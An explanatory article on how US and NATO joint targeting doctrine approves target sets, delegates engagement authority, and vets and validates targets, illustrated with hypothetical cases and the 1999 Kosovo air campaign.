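# Pre-approved target sets and engagement authorities in US and NATO joint targeting doctrine

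## What does it mean to approve targets in advance?

Joint targeting is the procedure that several armed services, such as an army and an air force, use together to choose what to attack or otherwise affect, and to match a weapon or other means to each target. In the United States and in NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, political leaders and senior commanders make many of these decisions before any pilot or gunner has a target in view. They approve groups of targets, decide who may order attacks on them, and set limits that lower-ranking officers work within.

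Two hypothetical cases show why higher authorities make these decisions in advance. In the first, analysts study a railway bridge for weeks. They learn what crosses it, which span would be hardest to repair and at what hour the fewest civilians are nearby, and a lawyer reviews the file. In the second, a mobile missile launcher leaves a shed and will be gone in twenty minutes. Nobody can compile a similar file or convene a cabinet in that time, so higher authorities must already have set any rules they want applied to missile launchers.

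### Targets, systems and sets

*Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for engagement or other action. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines the term more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to produce a physical or psychological effect. The United States has reserved the right to use its own definition when it takes part in NATO targeting.

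A target is something under consideration, and neither definition implies that attacking it is lawful. NATO warns its staffs not to read the word that way. A legal assessment has to come before any engagement.

A target matters mostly because of the system it belongs to. A target system is a collection of enemy assets that work together to perform a function. The Joint Chiefs give the example of air defence forces, which include radar sites, anti-aircraft guns, surface-to-air missile sites and airfields. An airfield can be divided further into runways, fuel, munitions and so on. Analysts break a system down this way to find the parts whose loss would hurt it most.

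NATO defines a target set in almost the same words as a target system, but adds a note that the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves target sets. The practical difference is that governments approve a set to define what their commander may engage, while analysts describe a system to understand the enemy. The term is not fully settled. NATO adopted this definition for one publication only, and the United States entered a general reservation against glossary terms that lack alliance-wide agreement or the paperwork for it. US planners also speak of target "sets", but loosely, without implying approval by a council.

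### Who decides, and under what law

The joint force commander leads forces from several services in an operation. NATO's current term is Commander Joint Task Force. Component commanders for air, land, sea and special operations forces serve under this officer, and their units carry out the attacks.

Target engagement authority is the authority granted to a commander to approve an attack on a target. Under NATO's definition, the holder may delegate it further if the grant permits, after considering the target set, the level of risk, the weapons or other capabilities involved and the likely collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. Planners write the approved authorities into the targeting annex of the operation plan. Whoever holds the authority must also follow the rules of engagement, which are orders that set when, where, against whom and how forces may use force.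 For example, a colonel with authority to approve attacks on launchers may not approve one across a border if the rules forbid attacks there.

Behind both stands the law of war, which some states call the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Four duties recur throughout targeting:

- Forces may attack only military objectives: enemy fighters, and objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.
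- Distinction obliges them to tell these apart from civilians and civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- They must take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible, in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available.

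Commanders and governments may add restrictions of their own for reasons of policy. They may never permit more than the law does.

The bridge is a harder legal case than the launcher because both commuters and troop trains may use it. NATO tells its staffs that if they doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they should presume that it is not. The United States rejected that presumption in a 2021 reservation, arguing that it is not part of customary international law and might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allied officers in the same headquarters could therefore have the same limited evidence about the bridge but start from different assumptions.

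NATO's targeting procedures do not cover close combat or limit the right of self-defence, so a patrol that comes under fire can shoot back without consulting a target list.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

US and NATO doctrine both divide targeting by time into deliberate and dynamic. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staffs know to exist and have planned action against. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staffs did not select in time for that planning but that require action in the current operating period, usually 24 hours. The category depends on the planning, so the same launcher could go through deliberate targeting on Monday, while parked in a known garrison, and dynamic targeting on Thursday, after it has driven off.

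In deliberate targeting, staffs give some targets a fixed time of attack and keep others "on call", meaning that the action is planned but its time is not set. Staffs plan for on-call targets deliberately but normally attack them dynamically. Dynamic targeting covers both targets that are already on a list of valid targets but were not included in the current plan, and unexpected targets, which staffs must evaluate from the beginning. NATO expects most dynamic targeting to involve targets that staffs already know are somewhere in the area.

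The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) replaced "planned" and "immediate", the main categories in their *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002), with "deliberate" and "dynamic". The 2007 edition also gave dynamic targeting its own sequence of steps, because recent operations had shown that it needed separate attention. Accounts of earlier wars often use the older terms.

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has designated as important or threatening enough to need an immediate response, even if that means diverting aircraft and sensors from other work. Such targets are not a third category alongside deliberate and dynamic ones. Without that designation, the launcher with its twenty-minute window is not a time-sensitive target, though a component commander may still treat it as critical. NATO allows forces to engage time-sensitive targets by the deliberate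 or the dynamic method, depending on the time available. US doctrine is slightly less consistent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include a diagram that shows time-sensitive targets spanning both categories, yet they write in the accompanying chapters that such targets are normally known but not located, as mobile ballistic missiles are, and must go through dynamic targeting. The diagram and the text are compatible if preparation is considered separately from execution. Staffs use deliberate targeting to identify these targets and rehearse against them, but the attack usually happens dynamically, when one is found.

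A "sensitive" target is one that a commander must refer to a higher authority, in the US case the President or the Secretary of Defense, for instance because of the political consequences of an attack or the harm it might do. A missile site can be both sensitive and time-sensitive, in which case referral can delay an attack that needs to happen quickly.

### What force the doctrine has, and which editions are public

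None of this doctrine is itself law. In the preface to the 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called their guidance authoritative and wrote that commanders would follow it unless they judged that "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". A notice on their *Joint Publications Operations Series* page, effective from January 2019, instead describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgement as paramount in all situations. Their 2020 instruction on the doctrine system, *CJCSI 5120.02E*, combined the two, describing doctrine as official advice that commanders should follow unless they determine that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Their *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) emphasises fundamental principles, best practices and professional advice.

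The difference matters for anyone relying on doctrine as a safeguard. A commander who skips a step that appears only in the manual has departed from advice, perhaps for good reasons, while one who ignores the rules of engagement has disobeyed an order. Knowingly bombing a working hospital that nobody is using for military purposes breaks the law, whatever the manual contains. NATO's text is also guidance for commanders and staffs, and member states can opt out of parts of it. The United States recorded ten reservations to the 2021 edition.

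The public can read the 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* through the Pentagon's reading room for released records, but it is unclear whether that edition is still in force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 2025, lists Joint Publication 3-60 among the current publications that readers can open online only with a military access card. The chart gives no edition dates, so the restricted text could be the 2018 edition or a successor. The publications page doesn't resolve this, because the only operations manual it makes public is the general one on campaigns.

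The 2018 manual is a sound guide to the structure of US targeting but a less certain one to its present thresholds and procedures. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026), for officers headed to targeting jobs, still teaches the manual's six-phase cycle, target lists, intelligence and validation checks, and steps for dynamic targeting. Some of the detail has changed. The school's reading list has version E of the US instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, whereas NATO was citing version C in 2021.

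NATO's position is clearer. Edition B of its targeting doctrine replaced Edition A on 9 November 2021. The British government publishes the full text on its page *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), last updated on 12 November 2021. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* of November 2021 as the most current version. There is no public sign of an Edition C, but one may be due, since NATO reissued the parent document, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), that August.

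### Three things an authority can approve

"Approving a target" can refer to three separate decisions, and people who argue about advance approval often have different ones in mind.

An authority can approve a class of targets without examining each one. When the North Atlantic Council approves air defence forces as a target set, it allows the campaign to target that part of the enemy's military. It cannot know whether a particular radar still works, whether the enemy has replaced it with a decoy, or who lives nearby.

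An authority can approve a particular target, such as a bridge, with its coordinates and its file. The central step is validation, the decision that the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. NATO keeps validated targets on one list. The commander approves a second, prioritised list drawn from the first, and this second list counts as a formal order to the component commands to engage. A validated target can stay on the first list for a whole war without being attacked.

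An authority can also approve a particular attack, such as striking a certain bridge tonight with a certain weapon, given what is on the bridge now. Target engagement authority covers this decision. Earlier approvals do not settle whether the attack should go ahead, even where the commander has already ordered the components to engage. Under NATO doctrine, those carrying out an attack should cancel or suspend it if the objective turns out not to be a military one or if they expect excessive civilian harm. Even when expected collateral damage is below a pre-approved limit, the commander must still judge, for each target, whether the harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

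Approving a class of targets therefore limits what may be attacked, but does not give permission to attack any particular member of the class. If families have taken shelter beside a radar in an approved set, attacking that radar may be unlawful even though the Council's approval of the set still stands.

For the bridge, the three decisions are made weeks apart, usually by different people, so someone making a later decision may catch an earlier mistake. For the launcher, only the class is approved early. The decisions about the target and the attack are made together within the twenty minutes, possibly by a single officer. The ceiling is easiest to mistake for permission in this case, because the class approval is the only decision anyone had time to consider at length.

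US terminology makes the mistake a little easier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the joint force commander validate "a target or set of targets" as time-sensitive, so "validate", which elsewhere means checking one object, can here cover a whole group. The commander thereby gives those targets priority and accepts a higher risk to engage them, but each launcher still has to qualify individually. The Joint Chiefs write that the same general standards of intelligence apply to the launcher as to the bridge, although the staff may know it in less detail when the attack goes ahead. They require enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for acting against it.

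## How does a planned target get from nomination to approval?

A fuel depot is easier to follow through this system than a missile launcher, because it cannot move. Suppose the depot lies outside an enemy city and has six steel tanks, a pump house and a yard where tanker lorries load. Staffs have time to put it through every step of deliberate targeting, which in US doctrine means the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the cycle into six phases:

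1. The commander sets objectives and issues targeting guidance.
2. Staffs develop targets and rank them.
3. Analysts work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect.
4. The commander decides on the list of targets, and component commanders assign forces to them.
5. Units plan and carry out their missions.
6. Analysts assess the results and may recommend another attack.

The phases can overlap, and staffs repeat them throughout a campaign. Most of the checks on whether the depot is a proper target come in phase two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out the data requirements and deadlines for that phase. In *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Aftergood (2016) reported the instruction's disclosure and highlighted its warning, printed in bold type, that careless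 target development can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. Version C followed in August 2018, a month before the public edition of the targeting manual, so some deadlines and procedures may have changed.

| Step | Record | Who decides | What can stop the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination for development | Nomination list; new target folder | The joint force | Staff cannot identify it as a distinct object that performs a function for the enemy |
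| Quality review | Folder at the intermediate stage | Independent reviewers in the joint force | Missing or poorly documented data |
| Vetting (optional) | Candidate target list; agencies' votes | Agencies vote, but the commander decides what to do about the votes | Nothing automatically |
| Validation | Joint target list or restricted target list | The joint force commander or a delegate | Conflict with the commander's guidance, the law of war or the rules of engagement |
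| Nomination for attack | A component's nomination list; folder at the advanced stage where feasible | The component | Other targets matter more in this period |
| Approval | Prioritised target list | The joint force commander or a delegate | The commander rejects the draft list or changes it |

The word "nomination" appears twice in the table because staffs use it both for the initial request to study the depot and for the request, possibly months later, to attack it.

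### From a fuel system to a folder

Suppose the commander's objective is to immobilise two enemy armoured divisions within a fortnight. The guidance issued in phase one covers priorities, the actions forces may take against targets, and any delegation of the power to validate targets or approve the prioritised list. Analysts then ask whether targeting the divisions' fuel is a good way to achieve the objective.

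The analysts begin with the whole fuel system, from wells and pipelines to refineries and the storage of finished products. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have them judge each part by its criticality, meaning how much the system depends on it, and its vulnerability, meaning how easily an attack could damage or disrupt it. One measure of criticality is "depth", the time between disrupting a target and seeing an effect on the system's output. Another is recuperation, the time and cost of getting the target working again. Vulnerability depends partly on reserves and spare capacity. If the armoured divisions already hold three weeks' fuel, destroying the depot will not stop them within two weeks, and the analysts should consider other targets.

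The resulting study may include a list of promising targets. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution staffs against treating this list as a convenient answer to what to attack. Each entry must still go through development, vetting and validation before it goes on an operational target list.

Any armed service, agency or combatant command (a major US headquarters responsible for a region or function) can nominate the depot for development. Analysts then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages and files with the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. They complete it in three stages.

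At the basic stage, analysts establish that the depot is a distinct object and record its identifying number, name, function, location and country, with a short description. The location is only approximate at this point, so they must mark the coordinates "for reference only" so that nobody uses them to aim a weapon.

Staffs also have to decide where the depot begins and ends. If it stands inside an air base, the base is an "installation" and the depot is one "facility" within it. Staffs vet and validate each facility separately, so validating the runway does not cover the fuel tanks beside it.

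At the intermediate stage, analysts must make a case for the target as well as describe it. They explain what the depot does for the enemy, why that matters, which parts are critical and how they expect an attack to affect the wider fuel system. They cite their sources and note civilian concerns nearby. They also record what intelligence the US would lose by attacking. For example, if US agencies are listening to the depot's telephones, destroying it might end their best source on the armoured divisions.

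Someone other than the developer then checks that the folder meets the standard and documents its claims properly. If it falls short, the reviewer returns it with detailed comments. If it passes, the depot becomes a candidate target and can go on the candidate target list. A well-documented folder can pass this review and still be wrong about what the depot is for.

### Vetting is an intelligence check

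In US doctrine, vetting a target means that intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the target's folder describes it correctly. They do not decide whether an attack would be lawful, and vetting alone does not clear the target for attack.

Under the 2016 instruction, the joint force sends its request to four agencies as standard: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. It can invite others. The agencies examine nine elements:

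- identification and name
- location
- function
- physical description
- functional characterisation, meaning what the target does for the enemy
- significance within the larger system
- critical elements
- the expected effect of an attack
- sources

Each agency votes within its own field of expertise. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. The vote concerns only accuracy, so an agency might agree that the depot supplies the armoured divisions and still think that bombing it would be a serious mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave that judgement to validation, although an agency can use its comments to ask for restrictions on an attack.

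Staffs may not count an agency's failure to reply as an abstention. They must document their efforts to get a vote and tell the commander or the validation authority that none arrived.

The main dispute is over how many targets need vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting but advised against it, because skipping could significantly raise their operational risk. In the 2018 manual the Joint Chiefs called vetting optional and wrote that it should not be a universal requirement. They reserved it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses. They also wrote that the agencies' responses do not restrict a commander's authority to attack. If all four agencies disagreed with the depot's folder, the commander could still attack, but would not share the risk with them.

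The confusion comes partly from the 2018 manual. Its account of validation begins "Once vetted" and describes validation as a check on "vetted candidate targets", as though every target had been vetted. A reader who goes straight to that passage could easily think vetting is compulsory.

Vetting is optional because there is a shortage of analysts. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting everything strains the agencies and leaves them less time for the doubtful cases. According to the 2016 figures, a normal vetting session covers about 20 candidates and allows ten working days for replies, or 48 hours for urgent requests. A campaign with 1,000 candidates would need 50 sessions, which would take 500 working days, or about two years, if held one after another at the normal pace. Sessions can overlap, and commands can justify larger batches, but the same specialists have to do the work.

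One objection is that the commander has to pick out the doubtful cases before anyone outside the command has examined them. Staff who have mistaken a civilian depot for a military one may be too confident to send it for vetting. US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners believed the building was a Yugoslav military supply office.

This objection shows that the policy depends on how well staffs recognise their own uncertainty, not that every target needs vetting. Four more opinions would probably add little to what analysts know about a tank park they have watched for years. A simple test would be to send the agencies a random sample of the targets that staffs considered safe to leave unvetted, and count how many descriptions were wrong.

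### Validation and the legal adviser

The legal check comes at validation, when a target validation board or similar body reviews the depot. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call validation "an operations and legal function". The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for validation but can delegate the decision to a general or admiral, typically the head of the operations staff.

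The legal adviser advises whoever holds that authority on whether the depot is a valid target under the law of war and whether forces should attack it only under certain restrictions. The adviser does not make the decision, and neither the 2016 instruction nor the 2018 manual describes a legal veto. A commander could reject the advice, but an attack that violated the law of war would still be unlawful.

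The adviser would first ask whether the depot is a military objective. The answer is fairly easy if army tankers fill up there every morning. A commercial depot that sells fuel abroad, and so helps pay for the war, is harder to classify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff record that the United States interprets "military objective" to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, although the treaty definition does not use that term. An allied lawyer relying only on the treaty's wording might advise against attacking the commercial depot.

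Legal advisers depend on the facts in the target folder. If the folder describes a military fuel depot, but the army left last month and the fuel tanks now supply hospital generators, even a careful adviser can reach the wrong conclusion. Validation cannot make up for weak intelligence unless someone at the board questions the folder's facts, which is another reason to take the objection to optional vetting seriously.

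Lawyers have other opportunities to intervene. The Joint Chiefs assign the staff judge advocate, the US legal adviser, to review target selection and force assignment. The adviser also covers agreements with host countries and can raise problems such as environmental damage. A depot that is a lawful target in principle may raise new concerns once planners propose a particular bomb and the wind is blowing towards the city.

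### What it means to be on a target list

If the authority validates the depot, staff place it on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if there are conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the two lists together a "menu" from which commands can choose. A candidate that fails validation comes off all the target lists for that plan. If it turns out to be a protected site, staff may add it to the no-strike list, which is not a target list.

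At this point the depot is valid for planning. Under the 2016 instruction, it becomes valid for engagement only when it reaches the prioritised list. The Joint Chiefs do not want staffs to drop a target from planning because of current concerns about civilian harm or the rules of engagement, since those can change. A depot next to a crowded block of flats can therefore be on the restricted list while a restriction forbids attacking it.

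Anyone entering a restriction has to state what it forbids, who imposed it, when and why, how long it lasts and who can lift it. Some restrictions concern the method of attack, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Others protect the commander's own plans, for instance if friendly troops expect to need the depot's fuel after they capture the city. Forces may not exceed a restriction without approval from the headquarters that set it.

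A target's place on a list can also expire. Each joint force limits how old the intelligence behind a target may be. Once the intelligence on the depot passes that limit, staff must notify the validation authority. If the depot then comes off the list, it should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. The general planning standards are looser. For deliberate planning, the Joint Chiefs require staffs to recheck target images at least every five years. In a crisis, staffs must recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin. A depot can change a lot in five years, so much depends on the limit the local commander chooses.

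### From valid target to approved list

Months may pass before anybody proposes an attack. When the air component wants to strike the depot in a particular period, it puts the depot on its target nomination list. Where feasible, analysts will already have taken the folder to the advanced stage, which overlaps heavily with phase three of the cycle.

They now need to know exactly what to hit and with what. Perhaps disabling the pump house would stop deliveries for three weeks without setting the tanks on fire. Certified analysts measure the aim points in three dimensions and state the margin of error. If they later find a mistake in an aim point's coordinates, they must delete the record and create a new one with a new identifier rather than correct the figure. This reduces the chance that a pilot and a planner use different coordinates under the same label.

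Planners match weapons to the aim points, check that each option is feasible and estimate its effects, including the expected harm to civilians. They also consider longer-term consequences, such as the cost of rebuilding the depot after the war. An option can fail at this stage even if the target is valid. For example, the force can't use a suitable missile against the depot if it has no authority to use lethal weapons in that country.

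The air component normally combines the nominations from all the components into a draft prioritised list. The draft often contains more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the line is only an estimate. If the depot is above the line, it could still be dropped for a more urgent target, and if it is below, it could still be attacked if extra aircraft become available.

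A working group of staff officers may go through the draft first. It then goes to the joint targeting coordination board, usually under the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander. The board's model agenda has five items:

- progress over the past 24 hours
- the commander's intentions for the next 72
- the components' plans for the next 24
- a broad review of manoeuvre, fires and intelligence collection over the same 24 hours
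- the prioritised list itself

The Joint Chiefs want the board to keep a broad view and not become too involved in tactical decisions. They expect staffs to settle most disputes about individual targets beforehand.

That makes sense for a board that meets every day, but it means the depot's folder gets its closest scrutiny before the most senior meeting in the process, during quality review, any agency vetting and validation. Board members mainly compare the depot with other targets and check that the whole list fits the campaign. If they assume the earlier reviews were done well, they are unlikely to discover mistakes in them.

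The joint force commander, or someone the commander has delegated, then approves the list, approves it with changes or rejects it. The 2018 manual covers this approval under both phase two and phase four, an example of how loosely the phases match the actual work. If the expected civilian harm makes the depot a sensitive target, someone above the joint force commander must also approve it.

Component commanders assign forces and issue orders. In phase five, the assigned unit checks that the depot still contributes to the commander's objectives and that its location is accurate. The mission can still be changed or cancelled at this point. In phase six, analysts assess physical damage separately from functional damage. For example, photographs might show the pump house in ruins while tankers continue to load through a temporary hose. Analysts may then recommend another attack because the first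 did not achieve its purpose.

### Keeping records

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staffs to use a shared intelligence database to record the agencies' votes, the result of validation, any restrictions and every decision about target lists. Anyone who removes the depot from a list must write down when and why. The Joint Chiefs do not expressly require staffs to record the lawyer's reasoning, although the folder has room for legal information.

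These records help the next officer who opens the folder. They are less dependable for someone investigating an attack years later, because the Joint Chiefs treat the database as a working tool, not a historical archive. Staffs must purge superseded versions of a target list or store them offline, partly to avoid confusion over which list is current. A headquarters that wants to archive an old list follows its own local procedures. The votes on the depot stay in the depot's record, but an investigator might find that nobody saved the list of other targets the commander could have chosen that day.

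### How NATO's process differs

The 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine removed all references to vetting, on the grounds that vetting is a national responsibility. It also introduced definitions of quality control, target validation and a Target Validation Board. NATO has its own procedures for checking a target folder and validating a target, but member states decide what their intelligence agencies do beforehand. Two depots on the same NATO list could therefore have received very different amounts of outside scrutiny, depending on which country developed them as targets.

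NATO has some analysts of its own. Its Centralised Targeting Capacity, based at RAF Molesworth in England, studies target systems, produces target folders and assesses damage. It also coordinates the support that member states provide.

The United States disagreed with parts of the 2021 text. It recommended that NATO copy the US procedure for the prioritised list, in which the air operations centre drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre uses it to plan the air attacks. It also refused to endorse a requirement for a gender adviser to review targets before validation. Gender advisers consider how an operation may affect women, men, girls and boys differently. In its reservation, the United States explained that its doctrine requires review by intelligence, operations and legal staff, but gives gender advisers no comparable role in developing or validating targets.

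The command's own intelligence staff must review every US target, but vetting is optional. If a target skips vetting, its only intelligence review comes from colleagues of the people who want to attack it.

The dispute over the gender adviser could matter at the depot if, for example, women from the city queue at a side gate each morning to buy paraffin for cooking. An adviser who studies daily life might notice the queue when analysts counting army tankers had missed it. US commands have civil-military staff who advise on protecting civilians and might notice it too, but the reservation does not include them among those who must review a target before validation.

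## How does NATO approve whole sets of targets?

In a NATO operation, the fuel depot must normally also belong to a target set that the North Atlantic Council has approved, such as "petroleum industry" or "military supply and storage", before the joint force commander may attack it. Member governments approve the set as a whole and will probably never hear of the depot itself. The Council decides by consensus, so a single member can block a set by refusing to agree to it.

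### From a headquarters draft to the Council

The Council first states the operation's objectives and any limits on it to the Military Committee, where senior officers represent the member states. The committee helps turn these into direction for the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands NATO's operations from SHAPE, a headquarters in Belgium.

In its 2021 targeting doctrine, NATO describes how the target sets are then approved:

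1. SHAPE's Joint Effects Branch drafts the sets with the joint force commander's staff.
2. SACEUR endorses the draft.
3. The Military Committee endorses it.
4. The Council approves it.
5. The Council sends the approved sets back through the Military Committee to SACEUR, with any further guidance.

When the Council approves a target set, it may also issue further guidance, adding its own criteria for attacks and requiring some decisions to come back to it. For instance, it could approve electric power as a set but reserve the decision on any power station that supplies a city. It also authorises the level of collateral damage permitted in the operation. SACEUR delegates that authority to the joint force commander but may withhold some of it.

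Military staffs write the first draft of the target sets, so governments usually react to categories they did not choose. A set called "transportation" covers both a military railhead and a bridge used by commuters. Ministers who want to treat the two differently have to notice that the set includes both and add a condition.

A commander who later needs another set can request one through the same chain. NATO expects this may happen several times in one operation.

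### What the operation plan must contain

The approved sets go into the targeting annex of the operation plan, which NATO treats as the main reference for all targeting in that operation. The annex must also cover:

- who holds target engagement authority, and which staff division leads validation
- the capabilities available
- the criteria for positive identification, for sensitive targets, and for the no-strike and restricted lists
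- the method for estimating collateral damage, and the casualty estimate that triggers notification
- a pre-approved matrix of time-sensitive targets
- who produces target material, what staffs must archive and how they will measure results

A colonel who wants to know whether she may approve an attack on the depot should find most of the answer here. The Council's approval makes fuel an eligible category, and the annex specifies whether the decision is hers and what she must establish first.

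NATO also calls for formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially during target development and when the commander approves the prioritised list. Including the advice goes further than the US instruction on target development. NATO's more detailed procedures are in a separate directive, 080-070, which *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) still lists.

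### Why the "general public" is a target set

NATO gives 24 examples of target sets for an operation against a state. This table groups them for convenience, but the groupings are not NATO's.

| Group | NATO's example sets |
|---|---|
| Armed forces and their support | Air defence forces; air forces and airfields; ground forces and facilities; naval forces and ports; space forces; missiles; weapons of mass destruction; military supply and storage; command, control, communication, computers and intelligence; cyberspace capabilities; military leadership |
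| Other leadership | Political; economic; religious |
| Economy and infrastructure | Industry; transportation; petroleum industry; electric power |
| Media and population | Adversary media; friendly or neutral media; general public |
| Sets that depend on the operation | Militant and criminal forces; forces, groups and individuals defined in the rules of engagement; special category |

NATO's definition of a target covers non-lethal action as well as physical attack, so a broadcast urging civilians to stay away from a battlefield could count as targeting the general public. Staff would plan the broadcast using the same process as for an air strike. NATO warns that an information activity may be lawful against a target that it would be unlawful to attack physically. It also rules out unilateral targeting of audiences in allied countries.

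The list is also broad because NATO sorts the sets by type and does not separate military from civilian facilities. The "electric power" set, for example, includes both a generator at an air base and the substation serving a maternity ward. A civilian facility in an approved set keeps its protection from attack unless it has become a military objective.

The wording is not entirely consistent on whether targets must belong to an adversary. Germany complained in a reservation that the 2021 edition limits targets to an adversary's entities, and said it would keep to the previous edition's understanding, in which targets can come from any actor in the commander's plan. Yet the 2021 edition lists friendly media as an example set, and the British government's web page for the doctrine still describes NATO's approach as covering a range of actors and "not only" an adversary.

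A target set's short title, such as "political leadership", reveals little about what governments have agreed to. One government may have had leaflets in mind and another cruise missiles, so the conditions attached to the set, the rules of engagement and the delegated authorities have to specify which actions are allowed.

### Targets outside the approved sets

Suppose the enemy starts launching drones from a fishing harbour, and no approved set covers it. The joint force commander cannot add the harbour on his own authority. Under NATO's procedure, SHAPE convenes a Strategic Targeting Board, which can return the nomination for more work or send it on to a Target Clearance Board. The Target Clearance Board presents it to SACEUR.

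The same boards also handle requests to attack a target beyond the commander's authority, to attack one on the restricted list, and to remove something from the no-strike list. SACEUR can approve some of these requests, reject them or refer them to the Council. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it.

Read as a whole, NATO doctrine lets SACEUR stop the harbour proposal but requires the Council's agreement to go ahead. The account of the boards might suggest that SACEUR could also clear the harbour, but elsewhere the doctrine has SHAPE submit unanticipated targets outside the approved sets for approval before it authorises any action, and lists this among SACEUR's responsibilities to the Council.

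Some targets inside an approved set also need approval at a higher level. The Council can direct SACEUR to identify sensitive targets, which then go through NATO's sensitive target approval and review process. Staffs normally identify these targets during the first two phases of the targeting cycle and put the valid ones on the restricted list. The depot might be a sensitive target if smoke from burning fuel would drift into a neutral country.

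### How a nation can withhold its forces

Council approval does not oblige every member to take part in every attack. Governments attach conditions, known as national caveats, to the forces they lend to NATO. For example, one government might forbid its aircraft to attack power stations, and another might accept less collateral damage than the Council has authorised.

Each nation can place an official, called a national approval authority, at SHAPE or the joint force headquarters to apply these limits. The official has their own legal, policy and targeting advisers, and can veto the nation's participation in a particular attack. Targets beyond the official's delegated authority go to the home capital for review. NATO asks governments to explain their caveats early and to identify in advance the targets they consider sensitive, because a review in the capital can use up the time available.

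In principle, a caveat withholds one country's forces and leaves the others free to act. If a Dutch official vetoes Dutch participation in the attack on the depot, the commander can look for another country's aircraft. A refusal in the Council is more powerful because it prevents NATO from approving the set.

A country's refusal may amount to a veto on the attack when only one or two countries have the necessary aircraft, weapons or bases. This applies even more to cyber operations, where member states keep control of their own capabilities and NATO may have no engagement authority over offensive ones.

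### Kosovo, 1999

NATO began its air war against Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Its member governments first agreed on a small class of targets, then needed a larger one.

The Council had been approving force in stages since the previous summer. It cleared a range of air options on 12 August 1998, according to *NATO Approves Kosovo Plans* (1998), a Pentagon news story. On 13 October, NATO (1998) announced that the Council had issued activation orders for limited air strikes and for a phased air campaign.

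The best available outline of the phases comes from *NATO's secret battle*, an article on a personal website, so the details may be unreliable. Phase one covered air defences and command bunkers. Phase two added infrastructure south of the 44th parallel, well short of Belgrade, which was included only in phase three. The governments therefore approved targets by location as well as by function.

NATO started with about 50 approved targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* describes them as air defence sites, communications relays and fixed military facilities such as ammunition dumps, with nothing in central Belgrade. Planners had data on many more, but the allies would agree only to limited action. They expected to need about two days, but the campaign lasted 78 days.

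Accounts differ over what the allies approved next. *Allied unity*, from the same personal website, reports that the allies agreed to phase two on 27 March and that some members refused to proceed to phase three. It says that three days later NATO's leaders told the ambassadors they were abandoning the phases but would still attack only strictly military targets. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1999*, a short US history of the operation, says instead that NATO moved to phase three on the ninth day.

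NATO's announcement at the end of the war fits the first account better. NATO (1999) reported that Secretary General Javier Solana terminated phases one and two and the "Limited Air Response" on 20 June, but it did not mention phase three. Probably the Council never activated phase three, and NATO bombed Belgrade under a wider reading of what it had already approved. If so, some governments kept NATO formally in phase two while the bombing went beyond it.

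NATO's master target list grew quickly, from 169 targets to more than 970, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division. These figures are not directly comparable with the initial 50, because a master list can include targets that nobody has yet cleared for attack.

As the range of targets widened, political control shifted to individual attacks. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, found that allies wanted to review particular targets for civilian harm and political sensitivity. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495, or about 64 per cent, also needed higher-level approval. The reviews often added two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended. Some cancellations came when aircraft were already on their way.

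Reviewing targets one at a time also broke up plans that depended on hitting several together. In one case, planners nominated several targets to stop production at an oil refinery. They received approval for only some, so the attack did not fully disable the refinery. Each refusal may have been sensible, but NATO accepted some of the risks of the attack without getting the result that was supposed to justify them.

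Later in the war, governments began to delegate approval by expected harm as well as by type of target. The commanding general received authority to approve mobile targets, and fixed targets where strikes were expected to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. According to GAO, commanders could approve fixed targets only if the targets were military-related and had a low estimate of collateral damage.

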